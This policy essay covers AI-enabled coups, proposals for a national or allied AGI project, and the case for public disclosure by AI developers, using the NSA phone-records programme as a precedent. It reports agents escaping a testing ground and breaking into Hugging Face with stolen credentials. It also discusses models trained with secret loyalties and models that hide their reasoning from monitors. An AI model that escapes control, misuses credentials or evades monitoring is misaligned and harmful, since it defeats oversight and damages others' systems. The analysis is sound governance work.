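Davidson and colleagues warn that a president could use AI to seize power, but they still recommend that governments oversee AI companies more closely. They want governments to build up technical expertise, require audits for secret loyalties, and make companies protect their models even from their own senior executives. They also want companies to share information about what their models can do, what rules the models follow, and how the companies use their computing power.

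The report reconciles the two by treating a government as several bodies with different interests. It calls for technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. It also calls for companies to share their best strategic AI with auditors, employees, board members and all political parties, so that if a president has an excellent AI adviser, the opposition has one too. Companies would share dangerous hacking and military capabilities much less widely, but still with more than one overseer. The report also raises a concern about merging AI development into one national project, because rivals could no longer check its work.

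Several of the recommendations restrict governments themselves. Government AI should not serve a party or help an office-holder stay in power. Armed forces should build their systems with AI from several independent developers, so that one hidden loyalty cannot spread through all of them. No single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and the most dangerous orders should go through several officers or need approval from several senior officials, possibly with a judicial veto. Companies should write such limits into their government contracts and train their models to follow the law. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, Davidson broadened the last idea, suggesting AI systems that report suspicious activity to several powerful people rather than simply obeying a chief executive or a president.

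The authors admit that a determined president could remove many of these safeguards. They reply that some would be hard for a president to remove alone, because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself and other powerful people would resist losing information or a share in decisions. They also think many leaders are opportunists. A president who would never plan a coup might still take power if AI advisers suggested an easy way to do it, so removing the easy opportunities could prevent most attempts. All leaders also have some reason to support the rules in advance, because none can be sure of being the one who wins.

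The reply about terms of service is the weakest of these, because the government can threaten to switch suppliers or use other legal powers against a company that refuses. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has since tested how much pressure a contract can withstand. Spreading information among branches seems more reliable, but it requires branches willing to oppose each other. A body inside the executive branch, such as CAISI, mostly gives a president another source of information.

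In their April 2025 report, Hadshar and her two co-authors said they believed countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work began at once. Hadshar is more hesitant in *Extreme power concentration* (2025), her profile of the problem for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, updated that December. She warns that people in authority might remove safeguards when they become inconvenient. She thinks it is unclear how easy the problem is to solve, and worries that badly executed plans could backfire. She still counts it among the most pressing problems in the world.

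### Oversight as a source of state power

A more sceptical argument is that oversight itself helps a government that wants to misuse AI. Officials learn from developers' reports which company has the most powerful models, what those models can do and how well the company protects them. A president who wanted to commandeer a model would find this information very useful. The power to stop a company also gives officials leverage, because a developer they can shut down within hours will hesitate to refuse them a favour.

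People who support some oversight have accepted parts of this argument. LawAI warned of executive overreach, and Khan saw value in avoiding a single government censor. Emergencies make the worry more serious. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) says states have historically used pandemics, security threats and economic shocks to expand their authority "through emergency measures that bypass normal democratic checks". It recommends that emergency AI systems expire automatically, that independent boards be able to revoke permission for them, and that governments report publicly on their use. Legislators could apply the same idea to oversight by making any emergency power to demand a company's secrets expire when the crisis is over.

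Keeping officials ignorant would not take away their power, however. When the US government suspended Anthropic's models in June 2026, it apparently understood the risk rather poorly but could stop the company anyway. It also had an army and the power to place priority orders. Abolishing reports would leave these powers intact and deprive legislators and judges of information they could use against a president. The sceptics have a much better case against confidential reports that only the executive can read, because these increase its advantage over everyone else.

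*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) disputes the premise that AI will strengthen the state. It argues that autonomous AI has a kind of power that does not come from law, and that governments become less able to control AI as they come to depend on it. The article cites the data company Palantir, whose chief technology officer said in 2021 that it aimed to become "the US government's central operating system". This is a good reason to fear suppliers, but it does little to reduce the danger from a president, because a president could gain power over civil servants even as the state as a whole became more dependent on a company. The president and the company could then help each other.

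### How plausible the scenarios are

Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup of the kind the report describes. Its scenarios are hypothetical and require AI to surpass human experts, governments to give it real authority, one person to control it, and everyone else to fail to react. The report acknowledges that the necessary AI is far more capable than anything available when it was written, and it makes no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. But there is historical precedent for both the motive and the method, since more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010.

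*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not enough to establish that a catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts one also has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The coup report's explanation is that people do the correcting and AI could replace them. This explanation is strongest for an army of robots and weaker for a government that has automated half its offices, because thousands of people can still object and the president still needs many of them.

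Unreliable AI is another obstacle, because a cautious plotter might not trust weapons to a model that makes mistakes or follows unexpected goals of its own. The authors reply that a coup could succeed with such systems for a while, until the AI seized power for itself. Governments can also do serious harm with much cruder tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems across different kinds of regime and finds that the features that enable authoritarianism are not necessarily tied to accurate or advanced technology. They include merging huge amounts of personal data, linking civilian and military systems, and relying too heavily on automated decisions. The study is about repression rather than coups, but it suggests that citizens could lose some of their protection well before a president could do without soldiers.

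Established democracies have elections, independent courts and armed forces with a strong tradition of obeying the law. Davidson agrees that American soldiers are very loyal to the Constitution and would be extremely unlikely to help a president overthrow it. But he argues that this protection depends on the soldiers, and a robot that replaces one will have whatever loyalties its designers give it. Replacing soldiers with robots doesn't remove elections and courts in the same way, though an executive coup works by weakening them over several years.

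Voters may also lose some of their economic influence. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens, and Davidson and colleagues expect something similar if taxes on AI companies replace taxes on workers. A strike would do such a government little harm. Hadshar lists several developments that could counteract this, including strong commercial competition, cheap access to good models and AI tools that make government more transparent. She thinks society might well adapt if it has enough time, but she mainly fears that AI will advance too quickly.

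## The case for a government-led AI project

A president might misuse advanced AI, but supporters of a government-led project argue largely that the alternatives are worse. If AI becomes as powerful as they expect, somebody will control it, and if that isn't an elected government, it will most likely be an unelected company or a rival state. Axios (2025) asked Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, about the fear that humans could lose control of such AI. He acknowledged risks, but said: "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." This is a reason to prefer that the US government hold the AI, but it doesn't address whether anyone could control it.

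Some people on the left want the state to take over AI development because they distrust the companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. His follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), rules out a generous buyout and suggests giving the owners "$20 and bus fare". He also objects that the companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but nationalisation would give their models to the same state.

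### The proposals of 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. According to Fortune (2025), he wanted the series to warn American elites as the diplomat George Kennan's "Long Telegram" had warned them about the Soviet Union.

Aschenbrenner thought that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could make a lead of a few months decisive in war, and that a chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the US government. He distrusted special company boards, which he said had collapsed the first time they were tested. (He presumably meant OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.) Democratic governments, by contrast, have courts, constitutions and generals who refuse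 illegal orders. He pointed out that the US military could already seize power, and that nobody restrains it by giving private companies nuclear weapons.

He also thought that no company could protect its models from a determined Chinese effort to steal them, and that competing companies would rush through the most dangerous stage of development. He expected regulation to be too slow for a year in which the situation changed every week and somebody had to decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay a training run by three months.

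Aschenbrenner expected a joint venture between developers, cloud providers and the government, resembling the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He did not necessarily want the government to own the companies. The developers would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would fund the project, and companies could pursue civilian uses once the immediate danger had passed. He was mainly forecasting that some such project, good or bad, would be under way by 2027 or 2028, and it is too early to say that he was wrong.

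The 12 members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission unanimously approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) in November 2024. The report's first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that at least matches humans in every cognitive domain and surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. The Commission wanted multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX rating" for AI equipment, the highest priority in the defence ordering system. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the Commission gave no specific investment strategy.

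One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, said that countries which exploit rapid technological change first can often shift the global balance of power, and that China was racing towards AGI. The Obsolete Newsletter responded the same day that the Commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". A passage quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* describes the two countries as "neck and neck", with the leader varying between critical technologies. Even if that was right, it did not show that China had an AGI programme.

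### What has happened since

The United States has not created a Manhattan Project for AGI, but its officials still talk about the need to be first. In November 2025 the Commission told Congress that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI will "control the encryption of the digital economy", though its main request this time was for a quantum programme, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). President Trump's executive order of June 2026 aims at "global AI dominance". The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* explains that the order nevertheless rejects licensing for frontier models and asks developers to voluntarily give the government 30 days' access before release.

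The White House has compared its Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in science, to the Manhattan Project. In *AI Is Not the New "Manhattan Project"*, a column published in Arabic, Tooze finds the comparison unhelpful because scientists, soldiers and officials led the Manhattan Project, whereas businesspeople with enormous conflicts of interest lead today's work. The funding also differs, since the government paid for the bomb in the 1940s, while several leading developers have committed $2.4 billion of computing to Genesis, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026).

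The US government has also considered owning part of the AI industry. President Trump raised the idea of public stakes in leading AI companies in June 2026, and the government already holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The White House accord of September 2026 did not address ownership, but its signatories agreed to admit independent evaluators. Townhall's columnist prefers this arrangement to years of rulemaking.

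### Degrees of state control

A government can gain much control over a developer without owning it. The Cairo Review predicts that the US government will proceed in stages, starting with reporting and testing, then conditions on training and release, then classified work and priority access to computing. It predicts outright seizure only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs. The table shows how the main arrangements would change who can see the work and who can refuse to cooperate.

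| Arrangement | Who can see | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with security requirements | Officials, as far as the contract provides; the company may see little of how they use its model | The company, by declining the contract; officials can then go to a competitor |
| Priority orders and classified work | Officials and company staff with security clearances | The company, on narrow legal grounds; individual employees, by resigning |
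| A government share with a veto | The government's representatives, if the share gives them a right to information | The government, over the decisions the veto covers; the company keeps its other rights |
| An allied partnership | The participating governments and companies | Allies and companies, mainly by withdrawing |
| One national project | The executive, the project's managers and any legislators they brief | Project staff, courts, and the legislature by cutting off money; no rival developer is left |

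A "golden share", which carries a veto, has an advantage over full ownership because it would let the government block a dangerous release while leaving the company free to reject a dangerous request from the government. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes it alongside two other ideas. One is public management of computing and power, modeled on the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the US government established after Congress turned down Henry Ford's bid for a dam and factories on the Tennessee River. The other is non-voting shares held by the public, which would spread AI profits more widely but give shareholders no power to block the company's decisions.

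Control can also be informal. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a 2025 forum post, describes a scenario in which officials visit each developer and politely ask to follow its progress. Broad export laws would make refusal risky, so the developer would probably agree. Officials would learn a great deal, but legislators and the public might not know the visits had happened.

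### A partnership with allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States build frontier AI together with its democratic allies and the leading companies. This partnership would operate alongside three other institutions. National regulators would assess large training runs in advance and eventually decide whether to authorise risky releases. An international agency would monitor the national regimes. A chips agreement would bar countries without certified regulation from importing the most advanced AI chips.

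Belfield expects the costs to become too high for almost any company. By 2030 a developer might use 10²⁹ operations to train a model, a thousand times the threshold in the American state laws, on a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. The $2.4 billion for Genesis would cover very little of that. He considers full nationalisation very unlikely, because the government would have to pay trillions of dollars for the companies or fight them in court over expropriation.

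He considers the closest precedent to be the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and in which allies receive access partly according to what they pay. He ranks private, national and allied AI projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. A purely national project comes first only on security, and he ranks it below private companies on resistance to misuse. The rankings are one researcher's judgements, but they support the elimination argument much less than one might expect from an advocate of government involvement.

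Under Belfield's plan, the US government would probably make the final decisions after notifying or consulting its allies. The allies could threaten to leave, which might give them influence because the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry. But the East Asian allies depend on the United States for defence against China, and Belfield doubts that they could find a substitute.

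An ally's leverage may also disappear once it has contributed. Aschenbrenner's model for a democratic coalition is the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to pool their nuclear work and not to use the bomb against others without mutual consent. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada mainly handed over research and scientists, but the United States excluded them from decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war. He discusses a safeguard against such exclusion, in which chips would begin a training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. That would give each ally a lasting veto over new training, but engineers would first have to develop the hardware, and the veto would not cover what the United States did with a finished model.

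*The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026) considers other designs. On Forethought's podcast, Rose Hadshar and Fin Moorhouse discuss one based on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. This design would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon.

### One Western project or several

If Belfield's pilot went well, the partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects, and chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to it. Allied governments would then have some influence, but Western developers would no longer compete with one another. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that a single project is probably worse on balance because it concentrates power, but acknowledges that this conclusion could easily be wrong.

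Rival developers have the expertise to notice a hidden loyalty in another company's model or a false claim about its safety, and a commercial reason to expose it. They also limit how far ahead any one project can get, and competition pushes them all to sell their best systems rather than keep them to themselves. A single project would not face these restraints. It would also work more closely with the White House than several projects could, because they would have to share the president's attention.

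The government's incentives would change too. A regulator that finds a dangerous flaw in a company's model can order the company to fix it, and the company bears most of the cost. If the government owns the project, the flaw embarrasses the government and the delay shrinks its lead, so officials have more reason to overlook the problem or keep it secret. The merger would also lower the chance of detection by removing rival experts, and the government would again set its own fine.

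Supporters reply that voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. This is a strong argument against leaving a decisive capability with one company, but a weaker one against having several companies under a regulator, since elected officials would oversee them too. The choice then depends partly on whether elected control works better through ownership or through law. Forethought suggests a compromise in which a central project does only the initial training and safety testing, then shares models nearly as good as its best with private companies that adapt and sell them. But a government could abandon this arrangement more easily than it could abolish competition between existing companies.

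Another reply is that a single project would be harder to steal from. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company met even level 3 of RAND's five security levels, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading US developer. Forethought agrees that one project would probably have better security, but expects it to attract earlier and more serious attacks. The Manhattan Project employed the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs despite its secrecy. The government could also provide or require strong protection for several companies.

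Supporters have a stronger argument when they say that a merger would reduce racing among domestic developers. Suppose five developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of releasing a disastrous model. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. A single project that was equally careful would have a 5 per cent chance, and its risk would have to more than quadruple before the merger made things worse. Real developers' risks are not independent, however, because they use similar methods and copy one another. Regulation could also reduce each developer's risk, as could competition over safety if customers can tell which models are safer.

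### Lead time, rivals and democratic control

The case for a government-led project assumes that the United States leads in AI and can keep that lead long enough to matter. Kyle Chan made only a conditional claim to a House committee on China, that the United States would have the decisive advantage "if everything boiled down to compute and the race to AGI". Later research by the Commission makes its 2024 proposal look weaker. Its *Two Loops* (2026) finds that open models reduce the computing power needed to put AI to work, so China could build an advantage from its factories' data even if export controls on training chips succeed. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that competitors would soon catch up with the first country to build AGI.

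The merger would also take time. Aschenbrenner wanted a couple of years to build a working joint laboratory, and Belfield's pilot would have to wait for the next generation of chips. If the lead is only a few months, it could be gone before the project trains its first model. Kuiken also told Axios that China could surprise the United States at any time and that intelligence agencies might not give warning. If so, officials could not know how long they could delay for safety work without losing their lead.

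A US project could also help to create the Chinese project that its supporters fear. Pooling Western computing might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause at the crucial moment, but Forethought warns that China might respond by merging its own developers, stepping up theft or blockading Taiwan. A project that politicians had justified as a race against China would also be hard to pause. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing currently steers its AI companies through computing, procurement and licensing, and has good reasons not to seize them, since a takeover could drive away their best researchers. It would consider harsher measures if US developers crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private companies with other priorities.

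Comparisons with nuclear weapons probably make this more likely. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, rejects them because his chips also run video games and medical imaging, though he has an obvious interest in selling chips. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Belfield hopes that an allied partnership could reassure Beijing by sharing redacted risk assessments, and that involving several governments would make a secret first strike harder to plan.

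The hardest assumption to guarantee is that the state will remain under democratic control. Aschenbrenner wanted a government project whichever administration was in power, and the powers Congress gave one president would pass to the next. He relied on generals to refuse illegal orders. If Davidson and colleagues are right that AI could replace those generals, the project would weaken the restraints that make a democratic government seem safer than a company.

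Secrecy makes it even harder for voters and legislators to control a project. The Manhattan Project's organisers hid its funding from Congress, the cabinet and the vice president. Aschenbrenner recognised the problem and suggested that the Senate confirm an AI project's key officials. Senators would then have a say in who ran the project, but they might still not know what it built. Belfield would add whistleblower protections and strong oversight by Congress and the courts.

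## The case for informing the public as well as the regulator

Confidential reports about AI companies leave a few people to decide who else is told, much as the Manhattan Project's organisers hid it from most of the officials who might have objected. If the office that receives a report misunderstands it, lacks the staff to act on it or would rather keep it quiet, nobody else will notice. Advocates of public transparency want legislators, judges, journalists, voters, rival developers and other governments to learn the same facts, so that no single office can suppress them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report safety-critical information to industry and civil society as well as to government.

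People outside the regulator can do things that it can't or won't. A rival developer may recognise a false safety claim, and a defence lawyer who knows that prosecutors use a certain model can ask whether it flagged her client. Informing them matters most when the government itself misbehaves, because voters, judges and officials can't respond to misconduct they don't know about.

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that do long tasks on their own, escaped a testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a detailed report on the incident in late August (Business Standard, *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over alleged breach of trust*, 2026). Within days, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI might wipe out humanity, which caught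 lawmakers' attention. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators more access (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A confidential report to California's emergency office would probably not have had this effect. But Altman's promise was voluntary, and METR could write its report only because OpenAI let it see the records.

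### What developers could publish

The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) came out in October 2024, soon after Governor Newsom vetoed California's earlier AI safety bill. In it, the policy analyst Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance and alignment researcher, proposed that developers tell the public when a model still in development reaches a major new capability. Developers would also publish each model's specification, meaning the goals and rules they train it to follow, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. The law would protect employees who report dangers.

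Anthropic later proposed a narrower minimum, under which large developers would publish their safety frameworks, as well as a system card whenever they deploy a new model or add a substantial capability to an existing one. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argued that this would give policymakers evidence about whether they needed to regulate further. But if the duty to publish begins at deployment, the public may learn nothing about a model that a company uses only internally.

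Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, try to fill this gap. They count any model that a developer uses for sensitive internal work, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use the same model. Their list of questions covers capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. If a company will answer only four, they would ask:

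- how far its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones
- what safety measures apply to the internal models
- which worrying behaviours it monitors, and what it will do if it sees them
- what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how

The table shows which abuses each of the main disclosures could reveal. Kokotajlo and Ball proposed the first three disclosures and the last, and Charnock and colleagues proposed the others.

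| What becomes public | Abuse by a company | Abuse by a government customer |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of unreleased models | Secretly keeping a far stronger model for its own use | Getting exclusive use of a model that nobody else knows exists |
| Model specification | Training a model to favour the company or its executives | Ordering a version that puts a leader's instructions above the law, if the developer must also publish changes made for governments |
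| Safety case | Using or selling a model without good evidence that it is safe | Using a model for work the safety case does not cover, such as choosing military targets |
| Internal tasks and human review | Letting AI alter its successors' training almost unchecked | Little, unless officials direct the developer's internal work |
| Who has access | Executives reserving the best model for themselves | Political appointees using a model that legislators and courts can't |
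| Monitoring and incidents | Hiding break-ins, or a model's attempts to escape control | Pressing the developer to keep a failure quiet |
| Reports by protected employees | Lying in any of the other disclosures | Making unlawful requests under a secret contract |

Publishing the specification probably does the most to restrain a government. If the developer in the earlier hypothetical had to publish the change that put the president's directives first, opposition legislators and the officials about to lose their jobs could object before any department installed the model.

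A published statement may still be false. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to check a report without access to the models. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later. This seems optimistic, because California's fines are small compared with a large developer's revenue. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* makes the more modest argument that if AI advances rapidly, transparency may be the only way for outsiders to know whether companies are responding adequately.

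### The secret collection of phone records

American telephone surveillance shows how much publicity can add to confidential oversight. From 2006 the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ordered phone companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA) daily records of their customers' calls. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The government relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let investigators obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. It persuaded the court that practically all call records were relevant, because investigators might need to search them later. Hardly anyone knew that the court had interpreted the published law this way.

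The programme had a good deal of confidential oversight. The secret court's judges renewed it more than 30 times, and the congressional intelligence committees knew about it. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on one of those committees, warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned to learn how their government was interpreting the Patriot Act, but secrecy rules stopped him from explaining why. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly", and Wyden could not say that this was wrong, although he knew it was.

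People outside the government had little chance of challenging secret surveillance in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a different NSA programme, which collected the communications of foreigners abroad. The Supreme Court rejected the case in February 2013 by five votes to four, because the challengers could not show that the government was intercepting their communications or was certain to do so. Only the government knew whom it was monitoring, and it would not tell them. Someone who suspected that the NSA had their phone records would have met the same obstacle.

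USA Today reported in 2006 that the NSA was collecting phone records, but the government did not confirm it and some of the companies denied taking part. On 5 June 2013, the Guardian published much stronger evidence: a secret court order to part of Verizon, leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer of that part of Verizon, so it could show that the order covered its own calls, and it sued within a week.

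In December 2013 two trial judges disagreed on whether the programme was lawful. The next month an independent federal board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised the programme. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in June, and the NSA stopped the bulk collection at the end of November. Public opposition and lawsuits took almost 30 months to end a programme that confidential overseers had allowed for seven years.

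Much of the surveillance continued. Under the new law, phone companies kept the records, but the NSA could ask for those within two steps of a suspect's number. In 2017 it obtained more than 534 million records this way, counting duplicates, from orders aimed at 40 targets. The NSA abandoned this system in 2019 after technical problems led it to receive records it had no right to. In 2018 and 2024, Congress renewed the programme at issue in *Clapper v. Amnesty*.

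A similar delay would be tolerable for some misuses of AI. If a tax office used a model to pick out the president's critics for audits, publicity could still protect most of them 30 months later. Publicity that late would not stop a president from putting obedient weapons around the legislature. The public would have to learn about such weapons while the developer was still training the model, when there would be little harm to report and voters might not see why it mattered.

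In the phone-records case, disclosure also depended on someone breaking the law. The United States charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, and he took refuge in Russia. It would have been better to publish the court's interpretation of "relevant" from the start, which would have told terrorists very little about whom the NSA was watching. The USA FREEDOM Act now requires the government to review the secret court's significant interpretations and publish as much of them as it can. An equivalent for AI would be to publish how a government interprets the limits in its contract with a developer, as well as the contract's wording.

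### Protection for employees

Outsiders can rarely tell when a company's public report is false, but its employees may be able to. In 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees, 11 of them from OpenAI, wrote in an open letter that they were among the few people who could hold the companies "accountable to the public". Sherry reports in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* that former staff bound by broad confidentiality agreements could lose equity they had already earned if they spoke out. The signers, who included Kokotajlo, wanted companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism and to create an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after official channels failed.

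California has adopted part of this. The safety employees whom SB 53 protects may report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people with authority inside the company. If one of them sues and shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Most other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. Much of what worries safety researchers is legal, so that law does not cover reports of it. SB 53 does not give employees a general right to talk to journalists or outside researchers.

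The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover workers throughout the industry, including contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, and members of the House introduced a companion bill. The act would protect people who report lawbreaking or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. They could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and a company could not make them sign these rights away. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

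OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in October 2026 shows how difficult it can be to apply such protections. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries Wall Street Journal reporting.

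On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security staff called in the three researchers, asked them to unlock their personal phones and wanted to see their Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Some of the chats used disappearing messages. OpenAI fired all three researchers on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In April 2024 the company had also fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, which he disputed.

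OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information more than once. Its statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, describes a breach of trust beyond what the researchers have acknowledged. The company denies punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said Wang's access to an executive's email was not in itself the problem.

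The researchers deny leaking confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from it first. Wang says she opened a sensitive email by mistake, reported it at once, and had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access to that inbox. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking.

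Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published what the three allegedly disclosed. SB 53 might protect the warnings Korbak and Balesni gave inside OpenAI, if those warnings concerned a specific enough danger, but it would not clearly protect their Signal conversations with an outside researcher. A court would have to decide whether the warnings or the conversations led to the dismissals.

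Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage other employees from speaking up. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and urged OpenAI not to use the firings as a pretext for dropping outside auditors. OpenAI agreed with their recommendations and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. Korbak suggested clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. These would let OpenAI protect its secrets and let employees know in advance which conversations might get them fired.

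A company can report a serious failure to California confidentially, and the public may not find out for months. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, which is a slight exaggeration because victims can speak too.

US intelligence staff can take complaints to inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees, but the law does not protect them if they give classified information to reporters. A soldier who learned that a military AI model obeyed the president over the law could therefore tell a senator, but the senator, like Wyden, might be unable to tell the public.

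### Attackers, trade secrets and classified work

Critics object that publication helps criminals and rival states. A description of how a company monitors its models could show an intruder, or a misbehaving model, how to avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues reply by distinguishing alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. Publishing the principles used in training reveals few weaknesses, but a monitoring system's design might reveal many. Charnock and colleagues would therefore give the public a general account of safeguards and send the details to regulators and trusted evaluators.

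This works less well when the headline is itself sensitive. If a company announced that it had moved most of its computing to internal AI research, competitors might hurry to do the same, and foreign spies would know which company to target. Charnock and colleagues would disclose such figures less precisely, or only confidentially if even less precise figures could encourage a race. But secrecy may protect less than companies hope. If Chinese intelligence has already penetrated the leading US developers, as *America's Superintelligence Project* asserts, secrecy keeps some of this information mainly from Americans. That still would not justify giving the same information to every criminal group.

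Companies also fear losing trade secrets. This objection is fairly weak for many of the proposed disclosures, because a company can tell the public what a model can do, what rules it follows and who may use it without revealing how it works. Companies already publish a good deal of this information voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had run a 24-hour alignment test before using Claude Mythos Preview widely inside the company.

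The objection is stronger for a model's architecture, or internal design. Current reasoning models write out steps before they answer, and OpenAI's researchers used these steps to investigate the Hugging Face attack. A new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would be commercially valuable but would make the model harder to supervise. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff access much like an employee's, but it lets employees withhold architectures because it considers the risk of leaks too high.

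Developers could publish a model's test results without revealing its design. Charnock and colleagues want them to use standard evaluations to report how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, and OpenAI says it has already released its own tests for this. The public could see from a falling score that supervision was becoming harder, and competitors would not learn how to build the model. This would require good tests and someone outside the company to check the scores.

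Classified government use is the hardest case, because neither the developer nor its employees may legally describe it, and advocates of transparency have only a partial answer. A government could publish the rules for its AI systems without revealing particular operations, and the developer could publish how many special versions it has built for government and whether any of them departs from its public specification. Technology companies have published similarly limited figures before. In January 2014, after Snowden's leaks, the US Justice Department allowed them to report the number of national security orders they received, in broad bands. This gave legislators and the public an idea of the scale, though not of whether any order was justified.

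A determined government could classify even those facts. The public might then notice only that a developer had stopped publishing a statement it used to make. Cleared legislators and judges would have to find out the rest, so public disclosure cannot replace confidential disclosure to other branches of government.

### How much to publish, and when

Full publication lets anyone check a company's claims and leaves the fewest opportunities for concealment. It suits model specifications, whistleblower rules and the terms on which governments may use a model, because people need to know these rules to object when someone breaks them. It is very poorly suited to the working details of safeguards. Too broad a duty to publish could also give companies a reason not to look for unfavourable findings, since they would have to publish every one. Charnock and colleagues raise this problem and suggest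 that outside reviewers could keep some findings confidential to encourage candour.

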